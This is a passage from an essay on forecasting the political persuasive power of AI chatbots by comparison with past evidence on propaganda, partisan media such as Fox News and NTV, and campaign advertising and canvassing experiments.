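A closely matching past case is of limited use if hardly anyone has studied it. Campaigns have used microtargeting for years, yet *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) describes the research on whether it persuades as "relatively scarce and scattered". A forecaster can widen the class to get more cases, but the added cases will tend to resemble AI influence less, a tradeoff Kahneman and Tversky described for book sales.

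*Combining Forecasts* illustrates the problem by asking whether the autobiography *Will*, which had just topped Amazon's nonfiction list, would be in the top three a week later. Of 15 earlier entries in the top three, 5 had stayed there. Only two earlier books matched *Will* more closely, having reached first place after a week in the top eight, and one of them had stayed. For each class, the forecaster estimated the error from imperfect resemblance and the error from the small number of cases. The closest class had so few cases that it should get only about a tenth of the weight of the broadest.

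The same reasoning works for persuasion. The likely error of a class average is roughly

error = √(b² + s²/n),

where b is how far the class's true average probably lies from the new case, s is how much results vary within the class, and n is the number of cases. Suppose a forecaster of companion bots can use 40 experiments on campaign messages or two studies of influence between friends. Results in both classes vary by 4 percentage points. The forecaster judges the campaign messages to be off by 3 points and the friends by 1. The likely error is then 3.1 points for the broad class and 3.0 for the narrow one, so neither is clearly better. Forty more campaign experiments would barely reduce the first figure. Two more studies of friends would reduce the second to 2.2.

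These numbers are invented. In practice, b is the hard one to estimate, because no amount of data about campaign messages can show how much a companion differs from them. A very large class can therefore look more reliable than it is. The formula also assumes that the known cases are a fair sample of their class, and for persuasion they often aren't.

### How cases get into a class

The most famous propaganda is famous partly because disaster followed it. Hitler's speeches are the standard example. In March 1925 Bavaria banned him from speaking in public, many other German states followed, and his party did poorly in state elections while the bans were in force. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, and between then and March 1933 he made 455 public appearances before an estimated 4.5 million people or more. His party's share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to over 37 percent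 in July 1932. This timing makes it easy to conclude that his speeches caused the rise.

*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested that conclusion by comparing changes in the vote near Hitler's appearances with changes in similar places he had not visited. Most estimated effects were within one percent of eligible voters in either direction, and hardly any were distinguishable from zero. Places he visited three or more times did not differ systematically from places he visited once. The one clearly positive effect came in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which Hitler lost. That campaign lasted six days, and he flew to 21 events while his main opponent did not campaign. Selb and Munzert remark that many historians had simply inferred the power of Nazi propaganda from the party's success at the polls.

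Their study measured what a visit added to everything else the party did locally, and would have missed any effect that spread evenly across the country, so it doesn't show that all Nazi campaigning was useless. *Going Viral* (2025) found that Nazi marches through Hamburg raised average support for the party, although support fell in some areas exposed to them. But a forecaster who attributed the party's whole rise from 3 to 37 percent to propaganda would greatly overestimate its effect.

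The selection of cases can also make persuasion look weaker than it is. Selb and Munzert point out that early research concentrated on American presidential elections. These pit two well-funded campaigns against each other, so any net effect should be unusually hard to detect. The average effect in such contests may be too low an estimate for a referendum in which only one side has a good chatbot.

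Published studies can also overstate an effect, because researchers are less inclined to write up experiments that found nothing and journals are less inclined to print them. Suppose a kind of message adds one point of support, and many teams test it with a standard error of two points. A positive estimate must exceed about 3.9 points to be statistically significant by the usual test. If journals print only estimates that large, every published figure will be at least about four times the true effect. A forecaster can reduce this bias by favouring large experiments whose researchers registered their plans in advance, and collections that include unpublished results.

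Great persuaders pose a similar difficulty, because people usually identify them after they have succeeded. If 1,024 equally skilled politicians each fought five contests at even odds, about 32 would win all five by luck alone, and biographers would try to explain their success by their charm. Real politicians do differ in skill, but a forecaster can learn little about what skill achieves from a class of "history's most persuasive people" unless it includes equally gifted people who failed.

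### Reference class tennis

Even with good data, forecasters can pick whichever class gives the answer they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". *Inside/Outside View*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, gives the example of one person who predicts the effects of the internet from the invention of agriculture and another who predicts them from television. Each claims to be following the record of similar cases, and neither has a way to persuade the other. In a dispute about AI persuasion, a sceptic might cite election advertising, while someone more worried might cite cults or charismatic spouses.

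As with the insurer, the data cannot settle which class to use. The economist Robin Hanson would favour categories that a substantial community of researchers has found useful on related problems. That standard favours canvassing over "world-changing inventions", but several candidates meet it.

The checklist can settle some of these disagreements. One of Druckman's contradictory pairs is a study that found campaigns persuasive and a review that concluded sizable effects were very unlikely. The study examined television advertising about same-sex marriage in ballot initiatives and measured opinions on the issue. The review covered effects on votes for candidates. A forecaster considering a carbon tax referendum has reason to use both, because the study is closer on topic and the review is closer on outcome.

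Daniel Kahneman advised using more than one reference class when several remain plausible. If their statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably sound, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking", he said in an interview that *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends weighting each class by its relevance and suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" as a reminder that there are others.

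Forecasters can choose weights to suit a conclusion just as easily as they can choose classes. The best protection is to write both down before looking up any rates. For a campaign bot, a forecaster might put 50 percent on canvassing, 30 percent on advertising in ballot campaigns and 20 percent on microtargeting, justifying each with a sentence from the checklist. After looking up the effect sizes, the forecaster may still change the weights, for instance on discovering that the canvassing studies measured turnout and not vote choice, but should record the change and the reason.

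Specialists already know most of the rates, so they can't choose reference classes without being aware of the results. They can ask a colleague who doesn't know the literature to fill in the checklist, or agree on the weights with someone who expects a different answer. They can also ask themselves whether they would keep a class if its effect were ten times larger. For example, a sceptic who would then drop canvassing was choosing it for its small effect rather than its resemblance to a chatbot.

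### Whether AI has any precedent

Perhaps none of these classes fits. Broadcasters could address millions of people but couldn't answer them, while canvassers could hold a conversation but only at one home at a time. An LLM can converse with millions of people, and it can draw on more facts than any canvasser knows. Each row of the table has only some of these features, and the combination may matter more than any single one.

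Much of the evidence for using reference classes comes from repetitive tasks such as Christmas shopping. In one study, students who planned their shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas but finished three days before. One year's shopping is a good guide to the next, but a new technology may change the causes that produced the old results. In such cases, Yudkowsky recommends working through the causal process and drawing only loose conclusions about its direction. He also complains that relying on a single reference class produces forecasts more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Hanson disagrees about unfamiliar cases. He argues that new theories are easy to invent and, where little is known, hard to check, so forecasters should stick to ideas that have already worked on familiar problems.

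Even if AI as a whole is new, a forecaster can use past cases for parts of the forecast. Most of the novelty is on the persuader's side, and the audience still has limited time, existing loyalties and a tendency to forget. The forecaster can separately estimate how many people will use a chatbot, how often they will discuss politics with it, how far a conversation moves them and how quickly the effect fades, using a different reference class for each question, and then combine the answers. For example, audience figures for earlier media help with the first question, and follow-up surveys after canvassing help with the last.

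This also fits what researchers think will limit AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that the number of people exposed to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suspect that the main constraint will be getting people to engage. If they are right, forecasters can learn a good deal from the audiences that earlier technologies attracted, even if no earlier persuader argued as well as an LLM.

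Splitting the forecast also makes disagreements easier to resolve. In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Stuart Armstrong argues that reference class tennis ends once people have a model that explains the outcome. If a government rewards schools for test scores, schools find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. People can understand this mechanism without arguing about which earlier policy it resembles. Similarly, if two forecasters agree on a chatbot's audience and the effect of one conversation, but disagree on how fast that effect fades, they know to look for evidence about the fading.

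The approach works less well when the parts depend on one another. An AI companion that wins a user's trust may become more convincing in each conversation and also take up time the user would have spent with friends who disagree. Estimates from separate classes would miss that connection. No reference class yet exists for the effect of talking to the same machine every day for several years, so a forecaster should give a wide range for that effect and say that it rests on judgment.

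## Print and broadcast propaganda and partisan news

Researchers have studied mass media for longer than any other class of persuader, and expert opinion about its power has swung between extremes. Governments on both sides of the First World War ran large propaganda operations, and many people concluded afterwards that skilled propagandists could persuade a population of almost anything. In *Public Opinion* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that citizens depend on other people's accounts to judge events they never witness. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe his citizens as "largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders". The political scientist Harold Lasswell examined the wartime campaigns in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927) and ranked propaganda among the most powerful instruments of the modern world. His evidence was mostly the propaganda itself and the aims of the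 people who produced it, and he had no way to compare people who had received it with similar people who had not.

Researchers came to see media as less powerful once they began interviewing voters. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly questioned the same residents of Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign, and Berelson, Lazarsfeld and William McPhee did the same in Elmira, New York, in 1948. After months of intense campaigning, most respondents were more convinced of the views they had started with. Very few switched parties, and those who did had, if anything, seen less of the campaign than others. In 1960 Joseph Klapper summed up this research by calling mass communication "more likely to reinforce the existing opinions of its audience" than to change them. The idea that media have "minimal effects" then dominated the field for decades.

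The panel studies were a big improvement on reading old leaflets, but they had a similar gap because everyone in Erie County could follow the campaign. Those who followed it most closely tended to be firm partisans already, so their loyalty shows little about the effect of exposure. Two well-matched campaigns may also have pulled voters in opposite directions, so that their effects cancelled out. And reinforcement can be a real effect if some supporters would otherwise have drifted away. To get a usable base rate, a forecaster needs cases in which some people received a slanted source and others did not, for reasons unrelated to their politics.

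### Fox News and NTV

The American cable industry supplied such a case. When Fox News started in October 1996, it had to persuade each local cable company to carry it, and most had few free channels. TCI signed early and Adelphia signed late. By November 2000, the company that had bought TCI offered Fox in about a third of the towns it served, and Adelphia offered it in about one in thirteen. Neighbouring towns got the channel in different years largely because of these negotiations.

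DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, compared how the Republican presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns with and without Fox News. The Republican share rose by 0.4 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it in the same congressional district, and by 0.7 points more when the comparison was within the same county. Towns that later got Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans in the elections before the channel existed, which makes it less likely that Fox arrived in places that were already turning conservative. Nationally, the effect was about 200,000 votes, which was small compared with the overall swing to the Republicans but probably enough to decide an extremely close election.

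The channel also raised the Republican share of the Senate vote by 0.7 percentage points, although it hardly covered most Senate races. So it seems to have shifted viewers' general outlook more than their view of George W. Bush. Some of the gain came from conservatives in Democratic districts who would otherwise not have voted.

DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated four persuasion rates, using a looser and a stricter measure of the audience for each of the two comparisons. Of these, 11.6 percent is the one usually cited.

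| Who counts as a viewer | Towns in the same district | Towns in the same county |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers watching in the past week | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Watched a full half hour, by diary | 11.6% | 28.3% |

The effect on votes is the same within each column, but the rate more than triples under the stricter definition because that effect is divided among fewer people. Forecasters face the same choice with a chatbot, since "users" could mean everyone who opened it last week or only those who discussed the news with it at length. They have to use the same definition for the rate and the audience figure.

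Russia's 1999 parliamentary election allowed a similar comparison. All the major television networks backed the government's party except NTV, a private channel that reached only part of the country. Its reach depended mostly on where it had inherited transmitters from a Soviet educational channel. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared areas that could and could not receive it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow derived their 10.2 percent persuasion rate from an early version of this study. The published version, *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), reports larger shifts: where NTV was available, the government's party did 8.9 percentage points worse, the main opposition parties did 6.3 points better, and turnout was 3.8 points lower.

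These shifts are around ten times as large as the one for Fox News in 2000. NTV had a much bigger audience, which explains part of the gap. It was also the only national channel giving viewers the opposition's side, while an American without Fox could still read a conservative newspaper or listen to conservative talk radio. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that NTV most affected people who knew little about politics and those who used few other sources.

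### Newspapers

In *Does the Media Matter?* (2009), Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan randomized exposure directly. They recruited 3,347 households in Prince William County, Virginia, that received neither the liberal *Washington Post* nor the conservative *Washington Times*. About a month before the 2005 election for governor, they gave some households a free ten-week subscription to one of the papers. The two papers covered the same events differently. One October morning, the *Times* ran a front-page story headlined "No tears for Saddam in Iraq", and the *Post* ran "Iraqis Say Airstrikes Kill Many Civilians".

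The *Post*'s 20 percent persuasion rate is based on an 11.2-point rise in the reported Democratic vote, measured only among people who said they had voted. The conservative *Times* also raised the reported Democratic vote, by 7.4 points, and the difference between the papers could easily be due to chance. Neither paper had a detectable effect on knowledge of the news, political opinions or turnout that year.

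Gerber and colleagues suggest that both newspapers had to report a bad autumn for the Republicans, including a widely criticized Supreme Court nomination and mounting casualties in Iraq. If so, the experiment measured the effect of reading the news more than the effect of slant. Chance may also have affected the result, because only 1,081 people answered the survey after the election. The persuasion rate varies between calculations too. DellaVigna and Kaplan got 10.9 percent for the same experiment, using the 7.2-point rise that Gerber and colleagues found when they included people who had not voted. A forecaster should give the 20 percent estimate much less weight than the Fox News estimates, although both often appear in the same table.

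In a much larger study, *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2009) found that a new Republican paper had almost no effect on the Republican share of the presidential vote. They collected records of American daily newspapers going back to 1869 and concentrated on the years up to 1928, when many papers openly declared themselves Republican or Democratic and voters had few other sources of political news. Whenever a paper opened or closed, they compared the change in that county's vote with the change in other counties of the same state. The data rule out an effect on the Republican share of more than half a percentage point. They also rule out partisan papers having changed the votes of 3 percent or more of their readers.

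The first newspaper in a county raised turnout by about one percentage point, and reading a newspaper made someone about four points more likely to vote. So people were reading these papers and reacting to them, but the papers did not persuade them to switch parties.

Part of the explanation may be that readers knew which party a paper supported. A reader who buys a paper called the *Republican* expects it to praise Republicans and can discount the praise. Publishers also chose affiliations that suited local opinion, which left few readers to convert. Brian Knight and Chun-Fang Chiang found support for the first explanation. In their study, newspaper endorsements influenced voters when a paper backed a party it usually opposed, but had no significant effect when it backed its usual side.

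Several British newspapers, including the *Sun*, unexpectedly switched their support to Labour before the 1997 general election. In *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media*, Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz (2009) compared regular readers of those papers with similar people who did not read them. They estimated that the papers persuaded between 10 and 25 percent of their readers to vote Labour. The readers chose their own papers, so some unmeasured difference between the groups could explain part of this effect. But most had chosen their paper while it supported the other side or neither side, so they are less likely to have chosen it because they agreed with its support for Labour.

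Discounting cannot be the full explanation, though. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no sign that Fox News's effect had shrunk between 2000 and 2004, and by 2004 every regular viewer must have known that the channel leaned right. If viewers had simply needed time to learn its slant, the effect should have faded.

### Fox News after 2000

Almost every cable system carried Fox News within a few years, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used channel numbers instead. People flicking through channels spend more time on low-numbered ones, and each cable system's numbering depended heavily on the order in which it had added channels. A channel number one standard deviation lower added about 2.5 minutes a week of Fox News viewing, which raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the people who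 watched more because of the lower number.

The effect seems very large for about two hours of extra television a year, but 2.5 minutes a week is an average. It could mean 25 extra minutes a week for one person in ten and none for the rest. The same method gave an imprecise estimate close to zero for the liberal channel MSNBC, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that every slanted channel has the effect Fox did.

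Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose channels that suit their views and the channels also shift those views. According to the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 points in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008. They attribute the growth to a larger audience and a more conservative channel. They also found that nearly 40 percent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had treated as lacking Fox in 2000 did have it. Correcting this reduced the estimated effect only slightly, to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

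The later figures need more caution than the one for 2000. Nobody observed the 2008 election without Fox News, so the model has to extrapolate from small differences in viewing to the removal of the whole channel. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, applied the channel-number method to every presidential election from 2000 to 2020 without such a model. They found little effect in 2004, when the model gives more than three points. The effect of a typical difference in channel position was about 0.37 points in 2008, which could have been chance. It was about 0.5 points in 2012 and about 0.6 points in both 2016 and 2020.

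Those numbers measure the effect of a small change in viewing, so the channel's total effect could be several points. They also show that its influence grew for more than a decade and then levelled off. In surveys of about 661,000 Americans, Ash and colleagues found that the same difference in channel position raised the share calling themselves Republican by about 0.75 points. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded in *From viewers to voters* that the channel had moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right. Years of viewing may change how people think of themselves, which a study lasting a few weeks would miss.

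Studies of general elections can also miss influence within a party. *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* (Li and Martin, 2025) examines the Tea Party, the conservative movement that challenged the Republican leadership in 2009 and 2010. Fox News did not noticeably increase attendance at the movement's rallies in April 2009, but by the 2010 primaries, greater exposure to the channel was bringing Tea Party candidates more donations and votes, mostly from committed Republicans. Candidates in a primary share a party label, so voters cannot use it to choose between them and have more use for what the channel tells them. This kind of influence would hardly show up in the Republican share of the November vote, even though it changed who the party's candidates were.

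### Radio in Germany, Rwanda and the United States

Many people consider Nazi Germany and Rwanda the strongest evidence of propaganda's power. Famous disasters are a biased sample, but hills and distance gave some areas of both countries worse radio reception than others, and researchers have used this variation to measure the broadcasts' effects. They typically calculate how strong the signal would be over flat ground and how much the actual terrain weakens it. They then compare places that differ only in how much the terrain weakens the signal, which removes the effect of living near a city with a transmitter. The method still fails if terrain affects politics in some other way, for instance by making a valley poorer.

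Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* that radio at first worked against Hitler. The Weimar government controlled broadcasting and used it for news favourable to itself, and Nazi support grew more slowly in places with good reception. Hitler took over the radio after he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. By the election of 5 March the effect had reversed, and places with good reception moved towards the Nazis, although the transmitters and the audience were largely the same.

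That campaign also involved arrests and street violence against the Nazis' opponents. These would distort the comparison if they were worse where radio reception was good, but they cannot explain why radio had helped those opponents before. Selb and Munzert found that Hitler's appearances in person hardly moved the vote, so the two studies suggest that control of a regular channel mattered more than his visits.

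Prior beliefs also changed the direction of the effect. After the Nazis had consolidated power, antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but fewer where antisemitism had historically been low. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas, 2018) found a milder version of this pattern in Ukraine in 2014. Russian television considerably raised the vote for pro-Russian parties on average. It was most effective among people who already leaned pro-Russian, and to some extent it backfired among people with strongly pro-Western views.

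The Rwandan radio station RTLM called for violence against the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used the number of people later prosecuted to compare participation in villages whose radio reception differed because of hills. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly a tenth of the violence, to the broadcasts. Much of the militia violence he linked to the station took place in villages near those with reception, apparently because participation spread between villages.

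Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of crime, and courts may have pursued cases more thoroughly in some places than in others. Scott Straus had already questioned the popular view that killers were obeying the radio in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). Most of the convicted perpetrators he interviewed said that other men, often local leaders or neighbours, had recruited them face to face. He concluded that radio had a limited effect and could not explain why most of them took part. The two accounts are closer than they first appear. If radio caused a tenth of the violence, that is terrible in human terms, but it leaves nine tenths to other causes, in a case that people often cite as proof of radio's power.

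Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, broadcast to tens of millions of Americans in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but campaigned against him in 1936. Tianyi Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, again used terrain to estimate the effect of exposure, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase cut Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics, who had more reason to trust a priest. Part of the effect lasted after Coughlin left the air, and places with more exposure to his broadcasts also bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War.

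Coughlin is probably the best historical example of an audience becoming attached to a single voice, but he could not transfer that attachment to a cause he chose. The presidential candidate he backed won about 2 percent of the national vote, and Roosevelt carried all but two states.

### A tabloid boycott on Merseyside

Very few studies follow a slanted source for decades. One that does concerns the *Sun*, which was Britain's best-selling newspaper at the time of the April 1989 disaster at the Hillsborough football stadium, which killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The *Sun* published false accusations against the supporters, and people across Merseyside stopped buying it, many of them for good. In the years that followed, the *Sun* campaigned hard against the European Union.

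In *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (2022), Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof used surveys from three decades to compare how attitudes to Europe changed on Merseyside and elsewhere in England. They concluded that the boycott of *The Sun* made Merseyside less hostile to the EU, by roughly ten percentage points. The change was concentrated among working-class people, who had been the newspaper's main readers, and among those who grew up during the boycott.

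The design is strong because the cause of the boycott had nothing to do with Europe. Its weakness is that the boycott affected only one region, where other changes may also have shifted opinion. Merseyside became eligible for large EU development grants in the 1990s, and Liverpool's politics had been diverging from the rest of England's since before the disaster. The effect was concentrated among former *Sun* readers, which suggests that the newspaper was responsible, since grants should have pleased other residents as well. Even half of the estimated effect would be far larger than anything Gentzkow and colleagues found for American partisan papers. Thirty years of exposure on one issue, about which few readers initially had firm views, may change opinion more than a few years of party propaganda.

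### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when committed viewers change channel. In September 2020 they offered 304 regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week, mostly at times when they would normally have watched Fox. They used quizzes to check that the participants watched. A control group carried on as usual. The maximum was about 30 hours of CNN over the month.

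Afterwards, the people who had switched were about five points more likely than the control group to believe that some people suffer long-term effects from Covid. They were about seven points more supportive of voting by mail, and 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won. Their views of Donald Trump moved much less, but they became more likely to agree that Fox would not report it if he did something wrong. This last result suggests that Fox influenced its audience partly by leaving out stories, since viewers could hardly correct for omissions they did not know about.

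The Fox viewers paid to watch CNN were some of the most loyal conservatives in the country, and the election was two months away, so the minimal-effects school would have predicted very little change. Watching CNN did have effects, but most participants went back to Fox once the payments ended, and the differences had largely disappeared by a later survey. A forecaster can infer that a month of different news may change what people believe about current events, and that the change fades if they return to their old source. The experiment cannot show what would have happened if viewers had switched voluntarily. Someone who prefers CNN enough to watch it unpaid would keep receiving its version of the news, but would probably have needed less persuading.

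### The effect of having no rivals

Several of these findings suggest that a slanted source has more influence when its audience hears little else. NTV had its greatest effect on Russians with few other sources. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, a single owner of all three cable news channels could influence elections substantially more than the separate owners can.

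The newspaper study is an exception, since partisan papers had no significant effect on votes whether or not they faced competition. The number of outlets each person uses may matter more than the number in their town. Fox was close to a monopoly for the viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment, who could have watched CNN at any time but seldom did until the researchers paid them to.

Comparisons between places also tend to miss the effect of a complete monopoly, because if every village hears the same broadcasts, none can serve as a control group. The NTV estimate covers one channel that departed from a nearly uniform message, and the German study covers a change in who controlled a monopoly. Neither measures the total effect of years of unopposed propaganda. That total may be much larger than these estimates, but people under a dictatorship may also repeat its slogans without believing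 them.

### What partisan media predict for LLMs

This class fits best when an LLM regularly tells people about the world with the same slant each time. Examples include a general assistant that many people ask about the news, the AI-written summary above search results, and a state-approved chatbot in a country that blocks foreign ones. A campaign bot that contacts a voter once is a poor match. So is an assistant used only for recipes and spreadsheets, because a user who never raises political topics sees little of the slant.

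For a country with a free press, the studies suggest a moderate effect. Suppose an assistant favours the carbon tax throughout the year before the referendum, 30 percent of voters regularly ask it about the news, and half of those voters do not yet support the tax. Fox News's persuasion rates for towns in the same district run from about 3 to 12 percent. At those rates, the assistant would raise support by between 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.03 and 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.12, or roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. If the referendum divides voters along party lines and everyone knows which side the assistant favours, the old partisan newspapers are a closer match, and the forecast should be near or below the bottom of that range. Rival assistants with the opposite slant would reduce the net effect further.

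Two features could raise the forecast. First, users may not realize that the assistant leans, whereas readers of a party newspaper could hardly miss its slant. The British papers that changed sides in 1997 are a better guide here, and their estimated rates of 10 to 25 percent are higher. Second, users may rely on one assistant for nearly everything they learn about the tax. In a country where the government controls both the press and the only permitted chatbot, the Russian and German evidence makes a shift of several points plausible. The German case is also the nearest precedent for a change of owner, because the Nazis took over a radio service that Germans already listened to, much as a company or government could change the slant of an assistant that people already use every day.

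An AI assistant's influence may be harder to measure than that of Fox News. Cable companies added Fox News town by town over years, so researchers could compare towns that had the channel with towns that did not. A company can change an assistant for the whole country in one afternoon, which would leave no such groups to compare.

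## Political advertising and campaign contact

Election campaigns work from lists of voters, so they can leave some names off at random and compare the two groups afterwards, which television networks can rarely do. Political scientists therefore have much cleaner evidence on leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits than on partisan news. Most of the evidence on these campaign methods suggests that they hardly change how Americans vote in a general election.

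### Forty-nine field experiments

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) first combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. They also asked other researchers for unpublished results and heard of at least five more experiments that had found no effect and nobody had written up. The table gives their average effects in percentage points of support, where possible among the people a campaign reached.

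| Contest and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary elections | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The first row means that a campaign contacting voters in the last two months persuades about one in 800 of them. On the most optimistic reading of the evidence, it persuades one in 175. The figure for primaries is much less certain, partly because the collection includes a few small experiments with very large estimates, one of them 42 points.

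This evidence was weakest on personal contact. The earlier experiments on canvassing and phone calls near election day had an average effect of minus 2 points with a standard error of 1.7, so a useful positive effect was still possible. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organization that supported Democratic candidates.

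In the randomized studies, voters took an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, and canvassers later visited them at home. The canvassers asked some voters which issue mattered most to them and explained where the candidates stood on it. They gave the others a placebo message. The researchers then surveyed everyone in both groups who had come to the door. This design avoids uncertainty about whether voters received the message, because everyone in the treatment group had heard it face to face.

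Four of these experiments measured support in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. Their average effect was about a quarter of a point, opposite to the intended direction, with a standard error of about one point. When Kalla and Broockman combined their new results with the older ones, the average effect of personal contact near election day was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

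Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation. The same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout by nearly two points in North Carolina in 2016.

### Early contact and unusual candidates

Kalla and Broockman found two circumstances in which campaigns persuaded people in general elections. One was contact long before the vote. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 5.9 points, but the effect had disappeared among the same voters by election day. The same programme's canvassing in the final weeks had no effect. An earlier study of campaign mail in state legislative races found the same pattern.

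The other circumstance was a candidate who held an unusually unpopular position and whose opponents had worked hard to identify the voters who would object to it. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many of them did not know that the Republican senator often disagreed with them on abortion. The letters corrected this and shifted their vote by 3.9 points.

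Working America also used its own experiments to choose which voters to contact. In North Carolina, its flyers attacked the Republican governor for supporting an unpopular law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well and white voters badly, so the organization removed many white voters from its list. In a briefing for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) put the gain from such targeting in one state at 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. But the follow-up studies compared changes in opinion between voters who had and had not been contacted, without assigning contact at random. Kalla and Broockman also warn that these few successes could be flukes among many failures.

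### Television and online advertising

Kalla and Broockman's best guess for advertising is also zero, but they had much less evidence for it. They found only four estimates of the effects of ads near election day, two for television and two for online ads. The most precise had an interval from about −2 to 1 points, and the least precise from about −5 to 7. Their average for all impersonal contact, 0.28 points, has a narrow interval of −0.27 to 0.83, but most of the studies behind it tested mail.

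Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested campaign ads during the 2016 presidential race. In 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned people to watch current campaign ads or an ad for car insurance, then asked them about the candidates. They ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people. The average ad moved opinions of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

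Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect concealed some ads that won many people over and others that drove many away. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from candidates about as well as those from outside groups. Democrats responded more to ads for their own side, but Republicans did not. Effects on vote intention had an estimated standard deviation of two points across experiments, and a statistical test could not rule out chance as the cause of this variation.

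Their results also show how publication bias could mislead a forecaster. Only four of the 59 favourability estimates are both large and statistically significant, and three of those are negative. The positive one was 0.43 scale points, according to a later list of errata, or almost nine times the average. If journals had printed only those four, readers would have concluded that ads have large, unpredictable effects.

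The largest collection of such tests comes from campaigns themselves. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 ads that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people through the company Swayable. The researchers had access to the company's entire archive, so failed ads were not left out. The average ad moved vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in other 2020 races and 2.3 points in the 2018 midterm races. The surveys measured opinion just after people saw the ad, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in ordinary life.

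*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment conducted with Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign in January 2006, before that March's primary. The researchers randomized when the campaign's television ads began in 18 of the state's media markets and how often they ran, while pollsters called voters every day. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for policy experiments, the heaviest advertising improved Perry's standing by six points. The average effect was 4.73 points in the week the ads ran and −0.17 points the week after. Radio ads had no significant effect.

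J-PAL calculates that the heaviest advertising schedule cost about $3 million a week. A five-point shift among 14 million voters is 700,000 people, so a week of advertising cost less than $5 per voter shifted, but the campaign would have had to keep paying until election day to hold on to them. Even that might have failed, since Kalla and Broockman report from the experimenters' unpublished data that the same advertising had no detectable effect closer to the general election.

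### Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram

Most of these experiments add one ad or one visit to everything else a voter sees. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) instead tested removing political ads. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with other ads. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week.

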